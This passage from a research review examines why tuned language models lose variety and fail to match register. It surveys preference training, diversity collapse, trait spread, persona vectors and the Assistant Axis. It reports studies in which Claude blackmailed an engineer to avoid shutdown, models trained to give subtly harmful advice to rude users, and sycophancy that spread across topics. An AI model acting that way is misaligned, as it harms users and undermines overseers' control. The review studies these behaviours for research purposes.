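Yun and colleagues conclude that the model trained without markup does about as well as the chat-trained model with a bare prompt. This is true for the longer stories, but on the short ones the model trained without markup is closer to the model that used chat format throughout, so the replies themselves must have caused some of the narrowing. Either the character or the task-like data could explain this, since the same replies contain both.

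The row for ordinary text is a small but direct test of whether task-like training data explains the mismatch. Variety hardly rose when a third of the training text contained no tasks. The model may have learned to write like an assistant only where there was markup, and freely elsewhere. All these scores measure variety without comparing the stories to human writing, so they can't show whether the bare prompt brought the stories closer to human fiction or only made them less like one another.

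In the Olmo study, the format can't account for the changes during preference training, because every tuned checkpoint used it.

### Familiar text and lighthouse keepers

Human annotators may reward text that feels familiar. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, call this preference typicality bias and argue that it is a widespread cause of narrowing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also uses the term. If annotators consistently rate the more conventional of two stories higher, training on their choices should make a model more conventional.

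Olmo's preference-training data doesn't fit this explanation well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote the rejected reply, so nobody compared the two. In another 125,000, a GPT model judged the replies. Human taste could influence the data only indirectly, through the models that wrote or judged the replies.

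*Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work by Wataoka and colleagues showing that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. But the paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable while barely changing how much the model favours predictable text as a judge. Post-training could therefore create a mismatch between how a model writes and which writing it rates highly.

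Training on pairs of replies written by two sizes of Qwen might narrow a model's style even if no judge scores the replies. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, further fine-tuning on only the preferred replies, which came from the larger Qwen, made a reasoning version of the model worse on every test, while training on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies improved it. The contrast training exaggerates whatever differences exist between the two models' replies. If the larger model's prose is also smoother and more even, Olmo's prose could become smoother than that of either Qwen model.

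In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced particular words back to the training data. They asked each of four models for a story 5,000 times, with no further guidance. About half of the 20,000 stories featured a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven stock words, among them "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

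One of the four models was a small Olmo, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data. The stock words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories in preference training, and 10.9% of those in reinforcement learning. This fits an explanation based on preferences but doesn't test it, because they counted only the preferred stories. Preference training pushes a model towards stock words such as "lighthouse" only if they are more common in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones.

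Stories with these words make up less than 4% of all the stories in Olmo's post-training. Most of the stories there involve fan fiction, games and sometimes adult humour, so the model isn't copying the most common kind. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may favour the safest stories, those without copyrighted characters or sexual content. If they are right, the lighthouse keeper would be an indirect effect of the assistant's caution, although nothing about him resembles an assistant. They leave this idea for others to test.

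### A general loss of variety

Tuned models also give less varied answers in tasks where tone hardly matters. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including code, maths, summaries and stories. The ordinary chat version kept 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, and a version trained to reason step by step kept 38%.

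The two versions went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages. The reasoning version lost 62% of its variety in fine-tuning, where its examples came from only two other models, and little afterwards. The chat version, whose examples came from more sources, had lost 38% by the end of fine-tuning and lost another 23% in preference training. This suggests that the data matter as well as the method. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the chat version's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned reasoning model rather than the base model.

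Other copies went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without example replies or preference pairs, and kept 93% of their variety. So reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't have to narrow a model much. In the stages that removed most of the variety, the model sees how an assistant replies, but it also sees what other models' answers look like.

Some of the lost variety is no loss to users, because it consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that errors made up more than 90% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems. On a test of following instructions, however, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted. For stories, which have no correct answer, a GPT judge preferred the tuned models' texts to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. A judge that favours predictable text would tend to produce the same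 result, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the tuned models' stories.

Better prompting doesn't seem to restore the variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gave each model all its previous stories before asking for another. Each model's stories became less alike, but the models' stories were still much more similar to one another than to human stories, and overall variety improved little.

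A loss this general can't be due only to a warm or courteous manner, which has little to do with how many ways a model solves an equation. But the loss of variety doesn't explain everything in the Olmo fiction study either. Variety between answers to the same prompt is different from adaptation between situations. A ghostwriter who always sent Sam the same short, casual message would show no variety but also no register mismatch. General narrowing would make a model's *New Yorker* endings more like one another, and do the same to its StoryStar endings, but it gives no reason to expect the two groups to become similar to each other.

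Li and colleagues found that five continuations of the same *New Yorker* opening varied less than half as much in style after preference training as they had in the base model. The final model's texts from the three sources also merged in style, which needs a further explanation of what draws them toward a common style.

### Prompts that ask for exposition

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) disputes that tuning causes the mismatch. Mahapatra counts 24 features, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models, then divides each feature's rate by its rate in a large sample of training text. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Averaged over the models, the ratio was 169 for headings and 0.03 for semicolons.

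Mahapatra attributes these ratios mainly to context shift. Training text includes all sorts of documents, but people mostly ask chatbots for explanations. Explanatory documents contain more headings than most, so a model that has correctly learned how they look will use more headings than its training text does on average. Starting a list or heading also makes more of the same likely, which adds to the effect.

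If that is right, base models should diverge as much as tuned ones. Mahapatra compared the average ratio over all the features in four pairs of base and tuned models and found no significant difference in any pair.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
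| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average change is a rise of 373%. The p-values don't support Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment training has no effect on stylistic divergence. A p-value of 0.26 means that differences at least this large would occur fairly often by chance if tuning had no effect. Concluding that there is no effect would require data that rule out any sizeable rise, and data with an average rise of 373% hardly do that.

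The test also had little chance of finding anything. In tuned Olmo, headings had a ratio of 2,097, which contributes about 87 points to the average of 104.6. Suppose the p-value comes from an ordinary t-test across the 24 features, and one difference, of size x, dwarfs the others:

> mean difference ≈ x ÷ 24
>
> standard error ≈ x ÷ 24
>
> t ≈ 1, so p ≈ 0.33

The result doesn't depend on the size of x, so even an enormous increase in one feature would not be significant. Counting how many pairs rose wouldn't help either, because a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.125 even if all four had risen.

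The 373% rise is no better evidence that tuning does harm. Headings are about 800 times rarer in the sample used for Olmo than in the sample used for the other three pairs. Using the other sample would lower tuned Olmo's ratio from 2,097 to about 2.6. Without the Olmo pair, the average change is a 99% rise, and the results for the other three pairs are inconsistent.

More broadly, Biber's objection to averages over all of English applies to the baseline. All 15 of Mahapatra's prompts ask for exposition, such as an analysis of remote work, while the baseline pools every register in the training text. A person writing a tidy report on remote work would also use more headings than the pooled text does on average. Context shift may well explain why chatbot text as a whole has more headings than the web as a whole, but finding out how much divergence is left would require comparing chatbot text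 with human reports on the same subjects.

Studies that match the register already remove this effect, because their human texts come from the same situation as the model's. Tuning still seems to matter in those studies. In Reinhart and colleagues' comparison, for example, the base models stayed near human rates and the tuned ones did not. Context shift can't explain the Olmo fiction results either, since nobody asked for an explanation. It could have an influence during post-training, if that consists largely of requests for explanations and the model keeps the resulting habits when it writes fiction, but this is the same as the explanation from task-like data.

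### Remedies as tests of the cause

A change to training can test an explanation if it alters only one suspected cause. Li and colleagues describe two methods for keeping variety during preference training. Lanchantin and colleagues choose pairs in which the preferred answer is good and rare, and Chung and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards answers for differing from the others.

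A researcher could use either method as a test by applying it to the fine-tuned Olmo model and separately measuring how much the endings vary within each source and how far apart the sources are. If both recovered, narrowing in preference training would be a good explanation for the lost adaptation. If the endings became more varied but the *New Yorker* and StoryStar versions still overlapped, something else would be causing the overlap.

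Li and colleagues also propose rewards that depend on the register, so that a model would be rewarded for giving a literary opening a literary ending. They haven't tested this. If it worked, it would show that a tuned model can learn to adapt, but not what had stopped it from adapting before, because a strong enough reward for matching the source might overcome either a trained character or a bias in the data.

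Mahapatra trained four small models from scratch with different strengths of a term that rewards less certain predictions. The strongest setting brought the average ratio to 0.78, which Mahapatra presents as close to the ideal of 1. But errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in that average. The model used "robust" 4.6 times as often as the training text and numbered lists 3.2 times as often, while several other features never appeared. It also became very poor at predicting text, with its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between) rising from 48 to 787. None of the four models went through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether post-training causes the mismatch.

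### What the stages can attribute to character

Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage of training a change occurred. In Olmo's fiction, the final stage of reinforcement learning altered little, and a good part of the loss of adaptation occurred during preference training. The comparison can't show how much of that part is due to the character and how much to everything else preference training teaches, because the same pairs of replies contain the assistant's manner, its usual subjects and the habits of the models that wrote them.

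The character also changed at that stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that preference training more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo gave in to users by agreeing with them. The two changes may still have separate causes. Training on only one half of the preference pairs at a time would help test this. When the researchers did so for agreement, the pairs written by two sizes of Qwen raised it more than the GPT-judged pairs did. If the Qwen pairs also did more to merge the three kinds of story, a common cause would be more likely.

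An easier check, which needs no new training, is to score ordinary answers from each public Olmo checkpoint, as for the pull index, on the same scales as the stories. If the stories are drifting towards the assistant's own prose, their scores should move towards those of the answers, and move most at the stages where the answers' scores change most. Even if they did, either the character or the shared data could have moved both, and only the experiment with different characters could show which.

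## How far trained traits spread beyond their training

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes an assistant's character and then measures its register. Several teams have come close by deliberately giving a model a trait in one context and looking for it in others. Some habits of speech appeared in contexts well outside those where training had rewarded them. But training meant to instil good conduct has often had little effect in situations unlike the training examples.

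### From one topic to another

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on code with security holes behaved badly in contexts unrelated to code. Interest in how far trained traits spread grew after this surprising result, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues later built datasets of unsafe advice, on subjects such as medicine and extreme sports, to study the effect.

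A team at Carnegie Mellon University used those datasets in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* to find out whether the spread can be forecast. They took five tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained them either to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. Each model saw the trait on one topic only. Across many training settings, the trait's rate on that topic and its rate on another, such as cooking or DIY, roughly followed a line:

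> Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ reverses the Φ in the formula for classifier accuracy. It turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β is the rate at which the trait grows on the new topic as it grows on the old one. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, the line gives:

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | Expected on the new topic |
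|---|---|
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 98% | 77% |

A line fit all 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison well, and roughly the same line fit models of different families and sizes. Forecasts for a model left out of the fit were less reliable, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. When the training topic was extreme sports and the new topic was medicine, Olmo had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

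Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so with these settings developers could reduce the spread only by teaching the trait less well. Training only the last three layers (the final steps in which a model processes text) did change the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers.

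Sycophancy spread almost completely to new topics. Whichever layers the researchers trained, a model that had learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about as often about money. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that manner carries over more than conduct, since the models and the method were the same for both traits. But the comparison covers only two traits, and their training data and topics differed. Sycophancy is also only partly a matter of manner, because a model that agrees with a mistaken user gives a wrong answer. Manner and conduct can be hard to separate in training too. The same paper cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), who found that teaching models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic and less reliable.

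Maiya and colleagues tested their 11 trained characters on a wider range of questions. They gave each model a real user's message and two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to answer in the manner of one trait without revealing which. A judge model guessed which trait the model had chosen, and 25,000 such answers gave a ranking of about 150 traits. Training raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so the same character had made different models much more alike. The loving character also came to avoid opposing traits such as arrogance. These rankings show which trait a model picks when it has to pick one, but the model might not show that trait when it isn't asked to.

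In one of their examples, the model's manner changed but its conduct didn't. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused in a single flat sentence. The sarcastic, casual and poetic versions also withheld the information, each in its own voice.

Researchers can also follow a trait inside the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains a method from Chen and colleagues, who compare a model's internal activity when it shows a trait with its activity when it doesn't:

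> persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Chen and colleagues also found that a shift along the vector can predict changes in behaviour. This suggests one way a trait might carry over. If training shifts a model towards warmth in general, and not only when it answers a user, the shift will still be there when it writes a story. However, the Carnegie Mellon team found that adding a vector for unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, whereas training spread the trait most from the early ones. Knowing where a vector works therefore doesn't explain how training spreads a trait.

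### Goblins outside their personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread beyond the personality it came from. ChatGPT used to offer optional personalities, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one called for playful language. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage this personality happened to favour creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

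The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. But as the creatures became more common there, they also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The starting levels were very different. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins, which works out per response at about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

> (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The same percentage increase is therefore a much smaller absolute increase outside the Nerdy personality. Still, a third of all goblin mentions were in responses to people who had not chosen it.

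The habit could have spread in two ways. Rewarding it in one setting may have changed how the model wrote in general. Or later training may have copied it, because developers reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Copying would explain why GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. It explains less well why mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt rose together during training. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, but the evidence is observational, and something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. Training a second model without the Nerdy reward would have shown whether the reward was responsible.

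Mentioning goblins has no obvious connection with being helpful or courteous, so the case shows that a habit can spread without expressing the assistant's character. OpenAI's staff noticed mentions of the creatures in Codex, the company's coding tool, but OpenAI gives no rates for different kinds of writing, so we can't tell from its figures whether they also appeared in news copy or letters.

### From stories to chat

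In *Story Imprinting* (2026), the tests differed from the training in the kind of text as well as the topic. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, on short synthetic stories about people, then tested the models in ordinary chat. In one set of 6,000 stories, 100 featured a helpful character who began to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. GPT-4.1 trained on this set gave such advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. When trained only on harmless stories, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

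The characters' tastes also carried over to Kimi, though no one in the stories stated them. The narration used body language to hint that a character liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, and the character gave good advice either way. The researchers then asked Kimi to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone.

| Stories used for training | Chose the spreadsheet task |
|---|---|
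| None | 36% |
| Neutral narration | 43% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% |
| Helper seems to dislike them | 16% |

The assistant picked up traits more readily from a helpful character than from a dismissive one. In another experiment, half of the stories had a helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and the other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. After training, the assistant took up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of tests and the dismissive character's in about 10%, averaged over runs that swapped the animals. The researchers call this the affinity effect. It also held when the characters switched to pirate talk or Shakespearean English.

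When a system prompt told the same model to be dismissive, it mostly used the dismissive character's habit instead. So the training had taught it both habits, and it used the one that matched the character it was playing. The researchers found a similar effect in a base model, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training.

The resemblance can be one that nobody would think to check. GPT-4.1 was trained on otherwise identical stories in which objects such as a branded cup linked some characters to elite universities and others to less selective ones. It adopted the elite characters' habit in 49.6% of tests and the other characters' habit in 21.7%. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first, the model's answers favoured future generations 54.8% of the time, about twice as often as when universities were assigned at random. The results were less clear when the model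 chose between charities. Training on stories with randomly assigned universities had already raised the share of choices for the future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%, and giving that view to the elite characters raised it only to 71.8%.

The trained models occasionally answered users with descriptive prose like that of the stories, narrating where they should have given advice. The researchers describe these replies as rare and filtered them out before scoring, although each was a register mismatch. After training on thousands of stories, the models mostly kept storytelling out of their chat replies but took on the characters' traits. This suggests that a model can learn a character's traits separately from the register in which they appear. However, the models had an easy cue for when to tell a story, because nearly all the training examples began with a request for one.

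If the affinity effect also works in the opposite direction, the assistant's habits should carry over most into characters who resemble it, such as a patient teacher, and least into the rude shopkeeper. *Story Imprinting* doesn't test this, and the effect may be hard to measure clearly in the teacher, whose language is already close to the assistant's.

### Traits that come with a role

A prompt can bring in traits that nobody asked for, without any further training. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, told five open models to be, for example, a nurse, a sad person or a libertarian. The models then filled in questionnaires, wrote an 800-word personal story and a set of Facebook updates, and answered questions about daily life, some of them within a short conversation. GPT-4o labelled the traits in everything except the questionnaires, which had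 their own scoring rules. To see how steady each trait was, the researchers computed its entropy:

> entropy = −Σ P log P ÷ log(number of possible labels)

P is the share of texts with a given label. The entropy is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. A split of 95 to 5 between "happy" and "sad" gives 0.29.

When the prompt named only an occupation, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.05 for happiness and 0.74 for political views (lower is steadier). When the prompt named the mood itself, the happiness score was slightly higher, at 0.07. Naming a job therefore nearly fixed each character's mood but not its political views. The score doesn't show where the mood came from, and Reusens and colleagues attribute such effects to both stereotypes and the models' defaults.

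It is more informative that models had trouble staying antagonistic, careless or neurotic, as we would expect if the assistant's agreeable character carried over. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to a preference for socially desirable answers, which may itself be part of the trained character.

This study covers more registers than the others in this section, but it treats variation between them as a fault. It counts a text as inconsistent if the text shows no clear sign of the trait. Someone with firm political views may not mention them when asked about music, but a model that did the same would lose points. Single questions of that sort account for much of the inconsistency in politics.

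### Good conduct that stays near its examples

Anthropic had the opposite problem when it tried to teach good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI with access to tools can reach its goal unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

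| Further training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that reason about ethics | 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | about 1% |

The second row is remarkable because every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. The advice in the last row is much further from the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. The advice data needed about a tenth as much text as most of the other training sets and did best on a broader audit. The content of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

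Training on dilemmas like those in the test could lower the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training used the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to the safety training for the Claude 4 models, almost all of which consisted of chat without tools. They suggest that in the dilemmas, the model read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI tends to go. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model's continuation suited the register of the prompt, but it included real decisions about which tools to use, and developers wanted the assistant's values to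 carry over to those decisions.

More varied training helped the trained behaviour carry over to new situations. When the training chats included more varied system prompts and tools that the model never needed, its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

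The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises badly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from inside the company that trains Claude, and it fits the pattern in *Teaching Claude Why*.

### What changed between training and test

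These studies are easy to read as evidence about register, but most of them changed something else.

| Study | Where the model got the trait | Where researchers looked for it | Change of register |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* | advice on one topic | advice on other topics | none, only the topic changed |
| Maiya and colleagues | chat in character | answers to real users' messages | not varied deliberately |
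| OpenAI | answers under the Nerdy prompt | answers without it | not varied deliberately |
| *Story Imprinting* | short stories | chat | yes |
| Reusens and colleagues | a prompt, with no training | questionnaires, a personal story, status updates, chat | yes |
| Kutasov and colleagues | chat, documents and stories | tasks with tools | partly, along with the format and the stakes |

None of these studies compares the model's language in the new context with what people write there. *Story Imprinting*, for instance, shows that a trait can cross from one register to another, but it doesn't measure how far the model's chat moved from human advice. The lines in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* may not hold across registers either, because the researchers fitted them only to questions and answers.

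### Why tone and values might spread differently

Part of the contrast comes from how far people want a trait to spread. The same amount of spread can look like leakage in one study and a failure to generalise in another. Suppose half of a trait's strength carries over to a new context. That is far too much if the trait is cheerfulness and the context is a report of a fatal accident, but far too little if the trait is refusing to blackmail people.

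Training data may explain much of the rest. An assistant can be warm in a reply on any subject, so nearly every training example reinforces warmth, and few show the assistant dropping its warm voice when the situation calls for another. Dilemmas about blackmail are rare in the data, and before Anthropic changed its methods, nearly all its safety examples also shared one format. The model would then learn to use the tone almost everywhere, but to apply the value mainly in situations that happen to resemble the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues' results with unused tools support the point about values, but there is less evidence about tone. If the explanation is right, adding texts without the assistant's voice to the training data should help limit that voice to the contexts where it belongs. Yun and colleagues ran a test with ordinary text, but they measured only variety.

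Tone is also easier for a model to apply than a value. A cheerful phrase fits into almost any sentence, but a model can't refuse blackmail unless it notices that an action amounts to blackmail. The need to recognise such situations doesn't always stop a trait from spreading, since GPT-4.1 learned from 100 stories to recognise insults in situations it had never seen. Kutasov and colleagues' success with advice also suggests that values can spread widely when training teaches the reasons for them.

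Another explanation is that traits belong to characters. Marks and colleagues' account of training implies that the Assistant's traits should appear wherever the model is still writing as that character. A chatbot asked for a news item may write it as the Assistant, in the Assistant's tone, while in a thriller it may write as some other AI, without Claude's values. The effect of the name Claude and the change in habits under a dismissive system prompt both fit this account. However, *Story Imprinting* notes that its results may conflict with it, since the stories contained no AIs.

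The goblin habit is harder to interpret because it came from the Nerdy personality but also appeared in the default one. This supports the idea of separate characters only if the two are similar enough for habits to pass between them. Researchers could always claim that similarity after the fact, so to test the idea they would have to measure how similar two characters are before training and then predict how much would spread.

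A fair comparison of tone and values would train one model on both, using the same replies. Every reply could show a character who is breezy and refuses to invent quotations. Researchers could then ask the model for news reports and a rude shopkeeper's lines, count the breezy features in each, and check the reports for invented quotations. If breeziness still spread further than honesty, the training topics and the test format could not explain the difference.

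## How models represent the assistant when they speak as someone else

If traits belong to characters, as Marks and colleagues propose, something inside a model should track which character it is playing. Researchers have looked for this in open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and found that some of the assistant's traits stay active when a model plays another character in conversation but are almost absent when it writes a story. This is puzzling because the clearest evidence so far that tuned models fail to adapt their writing comes from fiction.

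### Activations, directions and steering

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activations. A single number rarely means much, but researchers can treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space, such as the persona vectors in the last section, correspond to something recognisable.

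To find out how far a point lies along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The total is the projection. In an invented example with only two numbers, h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1:

> h = (2, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8)
>
> projection = 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.2

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, as with persona vectors, so adding 3v here would raise the projection from 5.2 to 8.2. If the text then changes in the expected way, the direction influences the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. But strong steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so strange output may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

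### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used these tools to locate the assistant among other characters. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work.

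A judge model separated answers that were fully in character from those that showed some of the role but in which the model still called itself an AI. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each group, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. Since the model answered the same questions in every role, the differences between the averages should mostly come from the role. But these differences reflect both who is speaking and how that character speaks, because a pirate's answers contain a pirate's words.

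Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these averages differ most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. In all three models, the first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the evaluators' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from that end, compared with at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine components.

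Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

> Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation over fully played roles

Its direction is close to that of the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

The axis probably doesn't capture all of a model's register. In Gemma, the second component seemed to run from informal or creative roles, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, such as theorist and summariser. The assistant was far from both ends. Gemma might therefore become chattier without becoming much less of an assistant. However, Lu and colleagues named this component by inspecting the roles and didn't test it by steering. They also found that the components of this "persona space" explained only 19% to 34% of the variation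 in activations during ordinary chat replies. They suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax, and many of Biber's features are syntactic.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When the base version of Gemma processed the tuned version's answers, its first component was nearly identical to the tuned version's, with a cosine of 0.93. When the researchers steered two base models towards the assistant end of the axis, their completions of the phrase "My job is to" mentioned therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. Some of the assistant's manner may therefore come from the way human professionals write, which would make it harder to tell a trained character from generic professional prose.

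### Playing a role while remaining an AI

To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end, such as debugger and lawyer, and asked the models questions like "What is your name?" In one case, Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it gave a typical answer, that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

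When steered more strongly away from the assistant, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. This makes the axis a poor tool for correcting register, because its far end is an average over many characters, including ghosts and bards, rather than a person texting a friend. Steering might remove the offer of restaurants from the message to Sam but add mournful, poetic language in its place.

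Directions for particular roles are more specific. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) steered models with vectors for six occupational roles. In Qwen, steering with one role's vector raised success on that role's criteria by 24.7 percentage points more than on the criteria for the other five. A judge choosing among the six roles picked the intended one for 36.9% of answers, compared with 17.0% without steering. A random direction of the same size had no detectable effect. But the effect was weak in Llama, and steering alone did not express the role more clearly than an ordinary role prompt did.

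### Requests that move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues studied drift in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, although that message depends on the conversation before it.

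Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the assistant end when asked to edit or refine a draft, but moved away from it when asked for a specific authorial voice, such as making a text rougher and more ironic. They count requests for a voice among the causes of drift, but someone using a model as a ghostwriter wants it to drop its own voice. The researchers didn't check whether the resulting prose was closer to what people write.

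Fifteen turns may also be too few to show how stable the assistant is. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift during long coding sessions, although coding kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the assistant. Of the 23 leading models in the study, some drifted almost immediately and one hardly drifted at all. The drift mainly affected behaviour involving identity or register, and a single reminder largely restored the assistant's register.

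### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to stop a model from moving too far from the assistant. Constant steering towards the assistant could harm a model's abilities, as Anthropic explains in its summary of the work, so their method acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

> h ← h − v × min(projection − τ, 0)

In the invented example, the projection was 5.2. With a threshold of 7, the formula subtracts −1.8v, which adds 1.8v and raises the projection to 7. A projection of 8.2 would not change. The researchers applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

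The effect on role-play depends on where the threshold lies. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-played and default answers, which they describe as roughly the assistant's average. If they counted from the role-play end, about a quarter of these answers would fall below the threshold. If they counted from the assistant's end, about three quarters would, including most answers fully in character. The second reading would fit better with the assistant's extreme position.

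In the paper's main safety test, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The paper reports no test of how well capped models play roles or write fiction, and a model could do well on all four benchmarks even if every character it played sounded like a professional adviser.

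A hint comes from a case study in which Qwen, told to play a broker in illegal financial information, still took on the role when capped but steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. This is the intended result for safety, but in a crime novel the same tendency could lead a villain to recommend legal investments, which would be carry-over of conduct. Lu (2026), *Assistant Axis*, a public demonstration that lets visitors compare a normal Llama with a capped one, even labels the two ends of the scale "Role-Play" and "Assistant".

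Because the models and the code are public, a test would be fairly easy. Researchers could have the same model write conversation, fiction and news with capping on and off, and score the texts on Biber's dimensions. If holding the model more firmly to the assistant character increases carry-over, the pull index should be higher with capping on.

### Speaking as the user

Simulated users offer more direct evidence that a role and its prose style are linked inside a model. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real chats, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They took the average activation at the start of the user reflections and subtracted the average at the start of the assistant reflections. Both reflections were about the same chat, so its topic should largely cancel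 out.

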